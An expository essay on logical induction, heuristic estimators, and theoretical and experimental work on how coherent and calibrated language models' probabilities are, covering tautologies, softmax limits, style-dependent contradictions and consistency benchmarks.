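**Prices converge.** The price of every sentence approaches a limit and eventually stays within any given margin of it. If a price instead fell below 0.4 and rose above 0.6 infinitely often, a trader could keep buying one share below 0.4 and selling it above 0.6 before buying another, gaining at least 0.2 per round forever.

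The limiting prices are coherent, meaning they obey all the laws of probability. The limiting price is 1 for every theorem, 0 for every refutable sentence, and the same for provably equivalent sentences. Prices on a particular day need not obey any of these laws.

**If a fast program can list a sequence of theorems, the price of the nth theorem on day n approaches 1 as n grows.** For any efficiently computable sequence of theorems and any margin of error, there is a day N after which the price of the nth theorem on day n is always within that margin of 1. The program has to write the theorems down but not prove them, and the proof of the nth theorem may appear long after day n.

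Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of a very slow program that always outputs 0, 1 or 2. No proof from the axioms covers all inputs at once, but each input has its own proof, obtained by running the program to the end. The sentence "on input n, the output is 0, 1 or 2" is quick to write, so the probability that a logical inductor gives it on day n approaches 1 as n grows, even if running the program on input n would take until day 2^n. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to G. H. Hardy learning to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after checking enough of them.

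Prices also become coherent early for families of sentences like these. There may be no proof yet of whether the output on input n is 0, 1 or 2, but the sum of the three possibilities' prices on day n approaches 1 as n grows. If a fast program lists pairs of provably equivalent sentences, the difference between the two prices in the nth pair on day n approaches 0. Similarly, the prices of the nth sentence in a family and its negation on day n have a sum that approaches 1.

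**Undecidable sentences have limits strictly between 0 and 1.** If the axioms do not refute a sentence, its limiting price is above 0, and if they do not prove it, the limit is below 1. Suppose the price of an unrefuted sentence fell towards 0. A trader could buy one share at 1/2 or less, another at 1/4 or less, another at 1/8 or less, and so on. It would never spend more than 1 in total, but it would own more and more shares, all worth 1 in some plausible world. The price may still be 0 or 1 on individual days.

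The consistency of Peano arithmetic is a good example, because Peano arithmetic cannot prove it. A logical inductor built on these axioms never assigns their consistency a probability that approaches 1. But for any computable function f, however fast it grows, the probability it assigns on day n to "no proof of at most f(n) symbols leads to a contradiction" approaches 1 as n increases. The inductor thus assigns probabilities near 1 to ever larger finite parts of a general claim, but not to the whole claim. Some theorists had wanted credence in a general claim to approach 1 as its confirmed instances approach all of them. No computable process can do this and also be coherent in the limit.

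Suppose that, in an efficiently computable sequence of decidable sentences, a logical inductor's price for the nth sentence on day n is about 0.8 for infinitely many n. If the share of those sentences that are true converges, it converges to about 0.8. The share may not converge, though. Garrabrant and colleagues describe sentences in blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, where all the sentences in a block are true if some hard-to-compute digit of pi is even and false if it is odd. A price of 0.5 is right for each sentence. But at least 1,000 of the first 1,111 sentences have the same truth value, so the share of true ones at that point is above 90% or below 10%, and a sensible reasoner looks badly calibrated. A test of calibration on related questions can go wrong in the same way.

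### Distant digits of pi

The sentences "the nth digit of pi is a 7" are too easy, because a program can compute the nth digit in a number of steps polynomial in n. Traders can therefore calculate it, and the price on day n approaches 1 or 0. Garrabrant and colleagues instead choose digit positions with the Ackermann function, which grows extremely fast. Its first three values on the diagonal are 3, 7 and 61, and the fourth is far too large to write out in decimal. The nth sentence is still short, but no trader has time to compute the digit.

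The price of the nth sentence on day n approaches 1/10 if no efficient rule, even one that uses the market's prices, can pick out an infinite selection of these positions at which 7 appears more or less often than one time in ten. Nobody has proved that this condition holds. Yuan notes that nobody even knows whether pi is normal in base 10, which would mean that every digit, and every string of digits of a given length, is equally common in the long run. The price of each sentence later moves to 1 or 0, when the deductive process reaches the digit.

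Suppose the price stayed at 1/5 instead. A trader sells one share for 0.20. Nine times in ten, the digit is not a 7 and the trader keeps the 0.20. One time in ten, the digit is a 7 and the trader pays out 1, losing 0.80. The average gain is 0.9 × 0.20 − 0.1 × 0.80 = 0.10 per share, or about 100 over 1,000 digits. The trader limits its risk by waiting for each digit to be settled before selling the next share. An early run of 7s could put it behind, but the long-run frequency of 7s is 1/10, so its losses are bounded while its gains grow without limit. If the price stayed at 1/20, the trader would buy shares and gain 0.05 per share on average.

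If all ten possible values cost 1/5, a trader can profit without assuming anything about pi. It sells one share in each value for a total of 2, pays out 1 on whichever is right, and gains 1. So the prices must sum to nearly 1 because each position holds exactly one digit. The prices are equal only if nobody can predict the digits.

This explains what is wrong with giving a probability of 0.99 to a 7. Someone who did so at position after position would lose without limit, but nothing in the theory rules out doing it once.

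### Objections to logical induction

The guarantees hold only in the long run. Changing a logical inductor's prices on finitely many days leaves it a logical inductor. Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of setting every price to 0 on the 23rd day. The criterion therefore cannot determine whether any single credence is reasonable, such as a credence of 0.9 in the Riemann hypothesis in 1996. Prices do come to follow a pattern while the proofs are still out of reach, so the results go well beyond waiting for proofs, as Garrabrant and colleagues reply. But this holds only from some day N onwards, and N may be enormous.

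It would help to know N, but in general nobody can compute it. Suppose a program could take any theorem and any margin and name a day after which the theorem's price stays within that margin of 1. We could then decide whether any sentence S is a theorem by running two searches side by side. One looks for a proof of S. The other looks for a case where the price of S is outside some margin after the day the program names for that margin. If S is a theorem, only the first search succeeds. If S is not a theorem, its limiting price is below 1, so the second search succeeds. But no program can decide which sentences are theorems of arithmetic, so the supposed program cannot exist.

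This means every logical inductor has the problem, and a better algorithm would not remove it. But the proof only rules out a bound that covers every theorem. Useful bounds may exist for narrower classes of sentences, and Garrabrant and colleagues leave the trade-off between running time and speed of convergence as an open question.

The algorithm is also too slow to be of practical use as it stands, as Garrabrant and colleagues accept. It tries lists of prices one at a time and checks each against every combination of truth values, and the number of combinations doubles with each additional independent sentence. It also does far more computing than any of the traders it has to withstand. Garrabrant and colleagues compare it to Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction, which weights every computable hypothesis by its simplicity. No computer can carry out Solomonoff's method exactly, but practical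 methods that combine many weighted predictors work on a similar principle. Garrabrant and colleagues suggest trying a small set of very fast traders in a limited field, with approximate prices, and say that only experiments could show whether this works.

Another complaint is that the algorithm cannot focus its computation on one question. A mathematician who cares about Goldbach's conjecture looks for evidence about it, whereas the algorithm works through all traders and all sentences alike. In the comments on Yuan's post, the philosopher David Corfield suggested that this leaves out one of the most interesting aspects of the field, which is what gives a mathematician a reasoned degree of belief in a conjecture. Often it is an analogy. He quoted the mathematician John Morgan as saying that experts had no consensus on the Poincaré conjecture until William Thurston placed it within a broader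 conjecture and found independent evidence for the broader one.

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, one of the theory's creators, replied that logical inductors do learn some analogies. If a fast program can list pairs of hard statements that are usually both true or both false, the two prices in each pair will converge, except where the market can do better by pricing them differently. Mike Shulman, a mathematician, doubted that many real analogies can be written as such lists. Morgan's example supports him, since the Poincaré conjecture and the broader conjecture were a single pair, not part of a long series of similar pairs to learn from.

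### Heuristic estimators

Mathematicians often estimate a quantity without any such record by assuming that things with no known connection are independent. In *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) asked whether an algorithm could do this. They worked at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), an AI safety research organisation.

Twin primes show how the method works. A number near one million is prime with a probability of about 1/13.8, or 0.072. If n and n + 2 were independent, both would be prime with a probability of 0.072², or about 0.0052. But n and n + 2 are either both odd or both even. Half of all numbers are odd, and an odd number of this size is prime with a probability of about 0.145, so a better estimate is 0.5 × 0.145², or about 0.0105. A similar correction for divisibility by 3 lowers the estimate to 0.0079, and correcting for all primes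 gives about 0.0069. Adding up the corresponding estimates for all numbers up to a million gives about 8,248 pairs of twin primes, compared with an actual count of 8,169.

Each argument in this example removes one presumption of independence, which moves the estimate up or down. None of the arguments is a proof, and a later one can always overturn the result. A heuristic estimator is a hypothetical algorithm that takes a mathematical quantity and a set of such arguments and returns an estimate, without running experiments or drawing random samples.

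Christiano and colleagues credit Terence Tao with stating the presumption of independence in almost this form. In 2012, Tao used it to argue informally for the abc conjecture, a central problem about prime factors and addition. Neyman's *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) mentions an older example, a heuristic argument for Fermat's Last Theorem that Paul Erdős and Stanisław Ulam gave in 1971, more than twenty years before Wiles proved the theorem.

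A heuristic estimator would have two advantages over a logical inductor. It could give a sensible estimate straight away, and a user could see which argument had changed it. Garrabrant and colleagues admit that their algorithm's updates are not very transparent. The great disadvantage is that Christiano and colleagues could not say whether a satisfactory heuristic estimator exists, whereas logical inductors certainly do. Their main open problem is to find an estimator that accepts good uses of the presumption of independence and rejects spurious ones. A simple candidate they examined proved inadequate.

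An estimator can go wrong even when all its information is true. Suppose a quantity is the sum of 100 terms, each either 1 or −1 and each hard to compute. With no further information, 0 is a sensible estimate. Someone then computes many of the terms and reports only ten that equal 1. An estimator that ignores how those terms were selected raises its estimate to 10, even though someone else could have reported ten terms equal to −1. One response is to require the estimator to behave well as arguments accumulate, and later work has looked for the right requirements.

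Neyman's thesis considers Boolean circuits, which are networks of "and", "or" and "not" gates. It focuses on two requirements for an estimator, linearity and respect for proofs. Linearity means that the estimate of a sum equals the sum of the estimates. Respect for proofs means that an estimator with a proof of a bound keeps its estimate within that bound.

*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) adds that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. If it now estimates 0.5 but expects further arguments to raise this to 0.6 on average, it should already estimate 0.6. Logical inductors have a similar property in the long run. For an efficiently computable sequence of sentences, as n grows, the price of the nth sentence on day n approaches the price that the inductor expects, on day n, the sentence to have on a given later day.

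The same work describes a "no-coincidence principle", the bold claim that every mathematical expression has some heuristic argument that adequately explains its value. If some patterns are true for no reason that a heuristic argument can capture, an estimator may stay wrong about them whatever arguments it receives. ARC hopes that heuristic estimators could eventually help people understand neural networks, but researchers would first have to find one.

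### Which parts apply to a language model

A logical inductor revises its prices every day as it receives new theorems, but a language model's developer fixes its parameters (the numbers that determine its output) when training ends. Unless the software adds new information to the prompt, the deployed model will give a conjecture the same probability next month as today, even if someone has proved it in the meantime. Nobody can therefore use such a model to test whether probabilities converge over time, whether their limits are coherent, or whether the limits for undecidable sentences are strictly between 0 and 1. A developer's successive models are not a substitute, because there are few of them and each comes from different data and training methods.

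Researchers can still test whether a model's probabilities at a single point in time behave like good prices. They can ask for the probability of each possible value of a distant digit of pi and check whether the ten probabilities are close to 1/10 and sum to 1. They can compare the probabilities of a statement and its negation, or of two equivalent statements, and measure calibration across a large family of questions. They can also look for a fast program that predicts, from a question's wording and the model's answer, whether the stated probability is too high or too low. Failing such a test would show that a simple betting program could make money from the model today. It would not prove that the model violates the logical induction criterion, which allows any finite number of mistakes, but someone who relies on the model's probabilities has more reason to care about its current errors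 than about the criterion.

A model's probability for a claim can change during the short time it spends on written reasoning. Researchers can collect many questions on which the model gives 0.6 before reasoning and average the probabilities it gives afterwards. If the average is 0.8, the first probabilities were predictably too low compared with the later ones, and a user without time to wait for the reasoning could have got closer to the later ones by reading every 0.6 as 0.8.

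## What theory predicts about a language model's certainty

Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks that pass a text through a fixed number of layers of arithmetic. The arithmetic and the training goal are defined exactly, so mathematicians can prove some things about a transformer's certainty without running one.

### Why the output never reaches exactly 1

The formula that turns a model's token scores into probabilities has the name softmax. If the N tokens in the vocabulary have scores a_1, a_2, …, a_N, the probability of token i is

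p_i = e^(a_i) / (e^(a_1) + e^(a_2) + … + e^(a_N)).

Raising e to any finite power gives a positive number, so every other token adds to the softmax denominator and keeps p_i below 1. With only two options, the probability of the higher-scoring one is 1/(1 + e^(−g)), where g is the gap between the scores. A gap of 10 gives a probability of about 0.99995.

In exact arithmetic, a first-token readout therefore always breaks the law that a tautology gets credence 1, but the violation can be tiny. At a gap of 10, the sure loss is only 0.00005 per share, so softmax does not explain why a model would give only 0.9 to "it is raining or it is not raining". In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, rounding makes the formula return exactly 1 once the gap exceeds about 17. The other readouts can reach 1 without rounding, since a model can write "100%" and a sampled readout is 1 whenever all the answers agree.

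### Recognising tautologies

A truth table for 100 basic statements has 2^100 rows, or about 1.3 × 10^30. Nobody knows a method of recognising tautologies that is fast for every formula, and complexity theory gives a reason to doubt that one exists.

P is the class of yes/no problems that an algorithm can solve in a number of steps polynomial in the length of the input. NP is the class in which every "yes" has a short certificate that an algorithm can check quickly. For example, a completed grid shows that a Sudoku has a solution. coNP is the class in which every "no" has such a certificate. Recognising tautologies is in coNP because a single row of a formula's truth table can show that the formula isn't a tautology. It is also coNP-complete, which means that a fast algorithm can translate every other problem in coNP into it. A fast way to recognise all tautologies would therefore prove that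 P = NP.

One pass through a transformer can do much less than a general polynomial-time algorithm. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) compares a pass to a circuit of logic gates. Each layer processes all positions in the text at once, so a longer text adds work to each layer but does not add layers. Under common assumptions about numerical precision, one pass can solve only problems in the class TC0, which are those that circuits of fixed depth and polynomial size can solve with "and", "or", "not" and majority gates. A majority gate outputs 1 if more than half of its inputs are 1. Multiplication of whole numbers is in TC0, so this limit does not rule out checking "17 × 23 = 391" in one pass.

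Long chains of dependent steps are harder. *Let Me Think!* (2025) gives the example of deciding whether two points in a network are connected, which a single pass cannot do for networks of every size under standard assumptions. Logic has a version of this problem. To work out whether A leads to Z from a long, shuffled list of conditionals such as "if A then B" and "if B then C", someone has to find a route through the list.

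Written reasoning helps because each pass can build on what earlier passes wrote. *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) credits Merrill and Sabharwal with showing that transformers can solve exactly the problems in P when the number of reasoning tokens is polynomial in the length of the question. Kolaitis and Sengupta report that transformers can simulate any computer program when there is no limit on the reasoning. These results show that suitable parameters exist, but training may not produce them.

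If P ≠ NP, even polynomially long reasoning isn't enough to recognise every tautology. Unlimited reasoning would be enough, since the model could fill in the whole truth table, but at a million rows per second a table for 100 statements would take about 40 quadrillion years. A model might do better by looking for a short proof, but whether every tautology has one is also an open question. *Efficient adversaries* (2026) notes that researchers have proved the relevant lower bounds on proof length only for very weak proof systems.

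### Assumptions that nobody has proved

The argument about tautologies assumes that P ≠ NP. The Exponential Time Hypothesis is a stronger assumption, which implies that the time needed to recognise tautologies grows exponentially with the number of basic statements. It is no longer a safe basis for arguing that the problem is hard, because OpenAI announced in October 2026 that its models had disproved it, according to Science Official's *OpenAI Claims AI Disproved 30-Year-Old Computer Science Assumption* (2026). Disproving the hypothesis would leave open whether P ≠ NP.

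On November 23, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, explains that the proofs concern the permanent, a quantity calculated from a square table of numbers. They show that circuits that only add and multiply need more than polynomially many gates to calculate it. Basu and Sabin (2026), in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*, report that most computer scientists believe P ≠ NP and that Aaronson now feels a proof "is not far". The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), dated December 4, discusses the Riemann hypothesis and the Navier-Stokes problem but announces no solution to P versus NP, another of the prize problems.

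Researchers have not proved that TC0 circuits cannot recognise every tautology. *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs* (2026) describes superpolynomial lower bounds for these circuits as a central open problem, and researchers lack strong bounds even for circuits three layers deep. A single pass very likely cannot recognise every tautology, but this has not been proved.

Even if P ≠ NP, the limit applies to formulas of unbounded length. We cannot infer from it how long a formula must be before a given model makes mistakes, or how often the model will make them.

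The limit also does not prevent a program from being certain of every tautology. A program could choose 1,000 rows of the truth table at random, keep them fixed, and give each formula a credence equal to the share of those rows in which it is true. Its credences would be coherent, and every tautology would get a credence of 1. But any formula that is false only in rows outside the sample would also get 1, and the hard part is telling these formulas apart from tautologies.

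### Truths of arithmetic

Theorem 3 of *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) implies that no algorithm, however long it runs, can filter a language model's output so that every true sentence of arithmetic passes and every false one is blocked. These sentences can use addition, multiplication and phrases such as "for every number". The result doesn't depend on any unproved assumption.

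The proof uses Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, which implies that no program can list exactly the true sentences of arithmetic. A perfect filter would make such a list possible, because a program could go through all sentences in order and print those that the filter passes.

If a researcher fixes a readout and counts every probability above 0.5 as "true", a language model becomes a filter of this kind and must misjudge infinitely many sentences. If it misjudged only finitely many, a programmer could correct those and obtain a perfect filter, which is impossible. Drawing answers at random doesn't avoid the problem, since Amer and colleagues prove that any randomised filter is wrong with probability at least 1/2 on some input.

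The theorem doesn't rule out correct verdicts on every sentence in a restricted set. An algorithm can decide every sentence that uses addition but not multiplication. For sentences of at most 1,000 characters, a finite table of correct verdicts exists, although no single program can produce the right table for every length. The theorem also sets no minimum for the average error, so a model could be right about almost every sentence that people ask about.

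The theorem is about sorting every sentence into true or false, which a model that expresses doubt doesn't have to do. The model could assign a probability near 1 only to sentences it has proved, a probability near 0 only to sentences it has refuted, and an intermediate probability to the rest. It would be right whenever it was nearly certain, provided its axioms were true and it made no mistakes in checking.

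### Measuring distance from coherence

*Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) uses bets to measure how incoherent a model is. The measure, called exploitability, is the largest profit that a bettor can guarantee when the shares bought and sold total at most one.

For any finite list of credences, exploitability equals the distance to the nearest coherent list, measured as the largest difference in any single credence. In the earlier example, the credences were 0.7 in a claim and 0.6 in its negation, and a bettor gained 0.30 by selling one share in each. Selling half a share in each gains 0.15. The nearest coherent credences are 0.55 and 0.45, which each differ from the originals by 0.15. Dragonevskiy credits this result to earlier work and proves it by treating the choice of bets and the choice of a coherent list as moves in a game, then using a minimax theorem to show that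 the order of the moves doesn't matter.

Logical induction limits how long its bettors can compute. Dragonevskiy instead limits how many related statements a bettor can combine. With two, the bettor can compare a statement with its negation, or the same statement in two wordings. With three, the bettor can also exploit inconsistencies that no pair reveals. Suppose a model gives 0.9 to A, 0.9 to B and 0.5 to "A and B". No two of these credences conflict, since a conjunction can be less likely than either part. But if A and B each have a 10% chance of being false, the chance that both are true is at least 80%. A bettor who sells the model a share in A and a share in B, and buys a share in "A and B" from it, collects a net 1.30 and never owes more than 1. The guaranteed gain is 0.30, which divided by three shares gives an exploitability of 0.10.

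Dragonevskiy's ladder theorem states that exploitability never falls as bettors are allowed to use more statements, and that it reaches its full value when they can use every statement. For a fixed limit, such as three, an algorithm can check a list of credences in polynomial time, but checking for full coherence is NP-complete.

Dragonevskiy concludes from this that any reasoner with limited computing power can be coherent only up to some rung of the ladder. That goes too far, because a condition can be hard to check but easy to satisfy. For example, the program that keeps 1,000 rows of a truth table is fast and coherent on every rung. Coherence becomes hard to achieve when the credences must also respect what the reasoner already believes, because finding even one row in which a given set of statements is true is NP-complete. A useful model must respect many such beliefs, so Dragonevskiy's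 conclusion is plausible for useful models if P ≠ NP.

### A perfect predictor that contradicts itself

Dragonevskiy's most distinctive theorem concerns the training goal. Developers first train a model to predict text, penalizing it by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. The model with the lowest possible average penalty gives each token exactly the probability that it comes next in that context.

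Suppose a collection contains 1,000 texts by two authors who disagree about one claim. Each wrote 500, and each favours a different style.

| | Formal style | Informal style |
|---|---|---|
| Texts by the author who asserts the claim | 400 | 100 |
| Texts by the author who denies it | 100 | 400 |
| Share of texts that assert it | 0.80 | 0.20 |

Here the correlation between style and author is 0.6, the difference between the two shares. For a correlation of ρ, the perfect predictor gives the claim a probability of (1 + ρ)/2 in one style and (1 − ρ)/2 in the other, which here are 0.8 and 0.2. A model that gave 0.5 in both styles would be more consistent, but its average penalty would be higher, 0.69 instead of 0.50.

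A bettor can ask in the formal style and sell the model one share in the claim at 0.80, then ask in the informal style and buy one back at 0.20. The payouts cancel, so the bettor gains 0.60 whether or not the claim is true. Dragonevskiy writes this profit as ρ. Under the paper's own rule that the stakes total at most one share, the bettor trades half a share each way and gains 0.30. This is also the distance from 0.8 and 0.2 to the nearest consistent pair, 0.5 and 0.5.

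The predictor is coherent within each style. In the formal style, for example, it gives 0.8 to the claim and 0.2 to its negation. Its probabilities conflict only between styles. More data or a larger network would not remove this conflict, because both would bring the model closer to 0.8 and 0.2.

Dragonevskiy accepts that a good predictor should use style, since style is evidence about who wrote a text. But he argues that this changes once people use the model to answer questions, because a user's choice of English or Russian, or of a formal or casual tone, is no evidence about whether a theorem is true. The penalty during training never compares answers to the same question in two styles, so it doesn't discourage them from differing. Dragonevskiy's remedy, tested in small training experiments, is to add a penalty for such differences.

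The reply is a convincing objection to using a text predictor as an adviser, but it does not show that the predictor reasons badly. The problem is clearest for necessary truths. Suppose the disputed claim is that 0.999… equals 1, which textbooks assert and many forum posts deny. The claim is true in every possible case, so coherence with the axioms of arithmetic requires a credence of 1 whether the model is continuing a textbook or a forum post. But the best estimate of the probability that the author will assert it is still 0.8 for the textbook and 0.2 for the forum post.

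How much of this remains in a real model has to be measured, because real texts contain proofs and corrections as well as assertions, and developers usually train models further after the prediction stage. The theorem also can't explain why a model contradicts itself within one style. Dragonevskiy attributes those failures to the network's limited capacity and the way it represents statements.

### How doubt adds up along a proof

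Each step in a mathematical proof may rely on a side premise, such as an earlier lemma. Suppose someone is certain of the starting point and takes ten steps, each relying on one side premise that they give a credence of 0.99. If the conclusion is false, at least one side premise must be false. The probability of that is at most 10 × 0.01 = 0.10, so coherence requires a credence of at least 0.90 in the conclusion.

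Dragonevskiy's version also allows for a reasoner who is slightly incoherent. Let "doubt" mean 1 minus credence. If each of n steps uses at most m side premises, each with doubt at most ε, and the reasoner's credences violate each rule of inference by at most δ, then

doubt in the conclusion ≤ doubt in the starting point + n × (m × ε + δ).

With δ = 0.005, the ten-step proof could reduce certainty by up to 0.15 instead of 0.10. The loss grows in proportion to the number of steps, so small incoherences add up gradually and don't suddenly produce nonsense.

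The loss reaches the full 0.10 only if no two side premises are ever false together. If the premises were independent, all ten would be true with probability 0.99^10, or about 0.904. If they were all true or all false together, the loss would be at most 0.01. For a very long proof, adding up separate doubts can give a useless bound. A doubt of one in a million about each of the 17 million lines in the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis adds up to 17, but doubt can never exceed 1. People trust the proof because they trust a few checking programs, and doubts about those programs apply to all the lines at once.

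The inequality sets a floor for confidence in the conclusion but no ceiling. If a model gave the conclusion of the ten-step proof a credence of 0.70, a bettor could buy a share in it, sell a share in every premise, and gain at least 0.20. But a credence of 0.999 would be coherent, because the conclusion might be true even if the proof contains a mistake. Dragonevskiy says a bettor could also exploit overconfidence in a derived claim, but this requires another constraint that sets a ceiling. One such constraint is that "Every side premise in this proof is true" cannot have a higher credence than the least certain of those premises.

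A language model's written reasoning does not automatically record doubt about each step. As Dragonevskiy points out, the model's final confidence may not reflect the risk of error at each step.

### Why next-token training can produce calibrated answers

These results don't establish whether a model's answers are right as often as its confidence suggests. Theory gives a reason to expect that they sometimes are, even though developers train the model only to predict tokens.

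Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) use a form of sampled readout in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*. They ask a model the same question 50 times and group the answers by meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as the same answer. The share of answers in the largest group is the model's semantic confidence. The model is semantically calibrated if, among questions where its semantic confidence is 70%, the most common answer is right 70% of the time.

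Suppose instead that the model were right only 60% of the time when its semantic confidence was 70%. It could then reduce its average penalty by giving slightly less probability to every wording of its most probable answer in those cases. Lowering 70% to 60% would reduce the penalty by about 0.02 per question. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense if and only if no adjustment based on its semantic confidence would lower its penalty.

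They then assume that training finds any improvement that is easy for the model to learn, which is plausible but has only partial theoretical support. The adjustment must also be easy to learn, and that depends on what the model can predict about itself. The model writes one token at a time, so to make "Paris" answers less likely, it must change the probability of the first token, before it has settled on a wording. It can do this if it can estimate, from the question alone, how often it would answer "Paris", which doesn't require determining whether Paris is correct.

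A model can be calibrated in this way and still contradict itself across styles. Dragonevskiy's perfect predictor gives the disputed claim a probability of 0.8 in the formal style, and 80% of the formal texts assert it. Its probabilities match what the texts assert, so they match the truth only if the answers in the data are true, as they mostly are in the question sets that Nakkiran and colleagues used.

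More than 650 evaluations tested the theory on models from the Qwen, Gemini, Mistral and Llama families. Two of the four question sets covered trivia and other facts. The other two were GSM8K, with grade-school word problems, and OpenMathInstruct-2, with mainly competition-level problems. Base models, which have had only the initial training in prediction, were nearly always well calibrated when they answered immediately, in a phrase or a sentence. Even models with fewer than a billion parameters were well calibrated, and more accurate models were not better calibrated. A weak model can be calibrated on hard problems if its answers vary widely and are seldom right, because its low confidence then matches its low accuracy.

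Models that had gone through further training were often overconfident. The theory does not require this, but it gives no reason to expect calibration from a model trained to maximise a reward instead of to predict text. A comparison of three versions of one Mistral model supports this explanation. The base model was fairly well calibrated, and so was a version trained to imitate example answers using the same kind of penalty as the base model. A version trained further on pairs of answers, where raters had preferred one answer in each pair, was much less well calibrated.

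Written reasoning also made models poorly calibrated on the mathematical problems, even base models. A model that needs several steps to solve a problem can't predict its final answer before it starts, so the mechanism no longer applies. To check this, Nakkiran and colleagues trained small add-ons to Qwen2.5 base models to predict the spread of the models' answers directly from the question. The models tended to be better calibrated where the add-on's prediction was closer to the true spread.

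Base models that reasoned before answering were underconfident. On a typical GSM8K problem, their most common answer was almost always correct, but many of the other attempts gave wrong answers. If 30 of 50 attempts agree, the readout is 0.60 for an answer that is nearly certain to be right. Models with further training were also underconfident on GSM8K when they reasoned, but they were overconfident on the harder OpenMathInstruct-2 problems. A user of such a model would have to adjust a readout of 0.60 upwards on easy problems and downwards on hard ones.

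## Experiments on simple truths and equivalent wordings

A transformer's arithmetic allows it to give "2 + 2 = 4" a probability extremely close to 1. Only experiments can show whether real models do so, and there have been very few. Researchers usually check whether a model's answer is right and rarely measure its confidence in statements nobody disputes.

### How sure models are that 2 + 2 = 4

One of the few direct tests is a small one from April 2026. In *From Scalars to Tensors*, Mason (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek V3 and Llama 4 Maverick to rate three statements: "2+2=4", "All bachelors are unmarried" and "It is raining or it is not raining". Mason calls all three tautologies, though only the last is one in the strict sense. Each model rated each statement three times, for 27 calls in total. Each rating consisted of separate scores from 0 to 1 for truth, falsity and indeterminacy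 (how far the truth value is unknown or uncertain), which did not have to sum to 1.

The mean indeterminacy was 0.031, compared with 0.739 for five doubtful statements such as "The number of stars in the universe is even" and "This sentence is false". But Claude never gave any of the three tautologies a truth score of 1, and it reported an indeterminacy of 0.05 for "2+2=4".

A perfect reasoner would have no such reservation, but the prompt required the models to list at least one limit on their assessment, so even a model with no doubts had to come up with one. The limits they listed included "language ambiguity" and "formal system assumptions", which concern what the sentence means. On a four-hour clock, for example, 2 + 2 brings the hand back to 0. Someone who thinks there is a 5% chance that the questioner means something unusual can give the sentence 0.95 and still be certain of the ordinary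 fact about whole numbers. Mason did not try to separate the two kinds of doubt by stating the intended meaning in the question and checking whether the remaining 0.05 disappears.

The test has other limitations. The figure of 0.739 is an average over five models, and 0.031 over only three of them. Mason included no well-known facts about the world, such as "Paris is in France", so the results cannot show whether models are surer of necessary truths than of such facts. Mason also included no plain falsehoods, such as "2+2=5", which might have scored just as low on indeterminacy.

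Larger experiments offer indirect support by finding answers that never vary. In *A Syllogistic Probe*, Zang, Ding and colleagues (2026) had models judge 24 forms of syllogism, an argument with two premises and a conclusion, such as "All S are M, all M are P, so all S are P". Each form had 400 examples, half in Chinese and half in English. For each form, GPT-5 gave the same verdict on all 400 examples.

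Next-token probabilities do not always rank impossible events below unlikely ones. *Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues, 2025) compared sentences describing the two kinds of event. Under some conditions, Llama 3, Gemma 2 and Mistral NeMo gave more probability to a car getting a parking ticket from "the brake" than from "the explorer", perhaps because brakes are more related to cars. But these probabilities measure how likely words are to appear in a text, and the study did not ask the models whether either event could happen.

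### Early failures with negation

Much of the early work on whether a model's answers are consistent with each other concerned the word "not". Kassner and Schütze (2019), in *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models*, had models fill the gap in pairs such as "Birds can …" and "Birds cannot …". The models often chose "fly" for both. Allyson Ettinger found the same weakness in BERT, a Google model from 2018, which completed "A robin is not a …" with "bird". These models had learned only to predict missing words, so their answers depended heavily on which words usually occur together.

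Later models that could answer questions directly still gave contradictory answers. *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* (2025) gives the example of Llama 2 70B, which answered "true" both when asked whether an albatross is an organism and when asked whether it is not an organism.

The strongest models have since improved greatly. *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks* (2025) describes a test with 380 sets of contradictory statements about the positions of objects. GPT-4o detected the contradiction in 15% of cases, while o4-mini, which reasons in writing before it answers, detected it in 99%. *Not What You Meant* (2026) used puzzles in which different formal readings of "not" lead to different conclusions. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol answered every puzzle correctly once the prompt stated which reading to use.

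*LogiConBench* (2026) reports that GPT-5 and Grok 4 Fast score above 95% on older consistency tests, so it sets a much harder task. A model sees two to five statements and must list every combination of true and false that is logically possible. GPT-5 did best, giving a completely correct list about 34% of the time.

### One question in five wordings

A model can also fail on much easier questions if someone rewords them. Gu and Chen (2026), in *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*, built CRTBench, a benchmark of 350 families of questions, with 50 in each of seven areas of logic. Each family has a base question and four rewordings, and the model must answer each with "Yes", "No" or "Cannot be determined". In the family below, every version also states that it is raining.

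| Version | Right answer | Rule | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Yes | If it is raining, the ground is wet | Is the ground wet? |
| Contrapositive | Yes | If the ground is not wet, it is not raining | Is the ground wet? |
| Double negation | Yes | As in the base | Is it not the case that the ground is not wet? |
| Negation flip | No | As in the base | Is the ground not wet? |
| Passive voice | Yes | As in the base | Is the ground made wet? |

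Gu and Chen count a family as consistent only if all five answers are right. They ran the tests in April 2026, a month after OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), so newer models may do better. The table gives percentages, and its three middle columns show how often a model answered both the base question and that column's rewording correctly.

| Model | Base question | Contrapositive | Double negation | Passive voice | Whole family |
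|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 98.9 | 72.4 | 84.6 | 98.7 | 60.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.9 | 93.8 | 93.1 | 98.7 | 86.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 95.1 | 92.8 | 93.1 | 94.0 | 86.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.9 | 95.9 | 96.0 | 94.3 | 89.4 |
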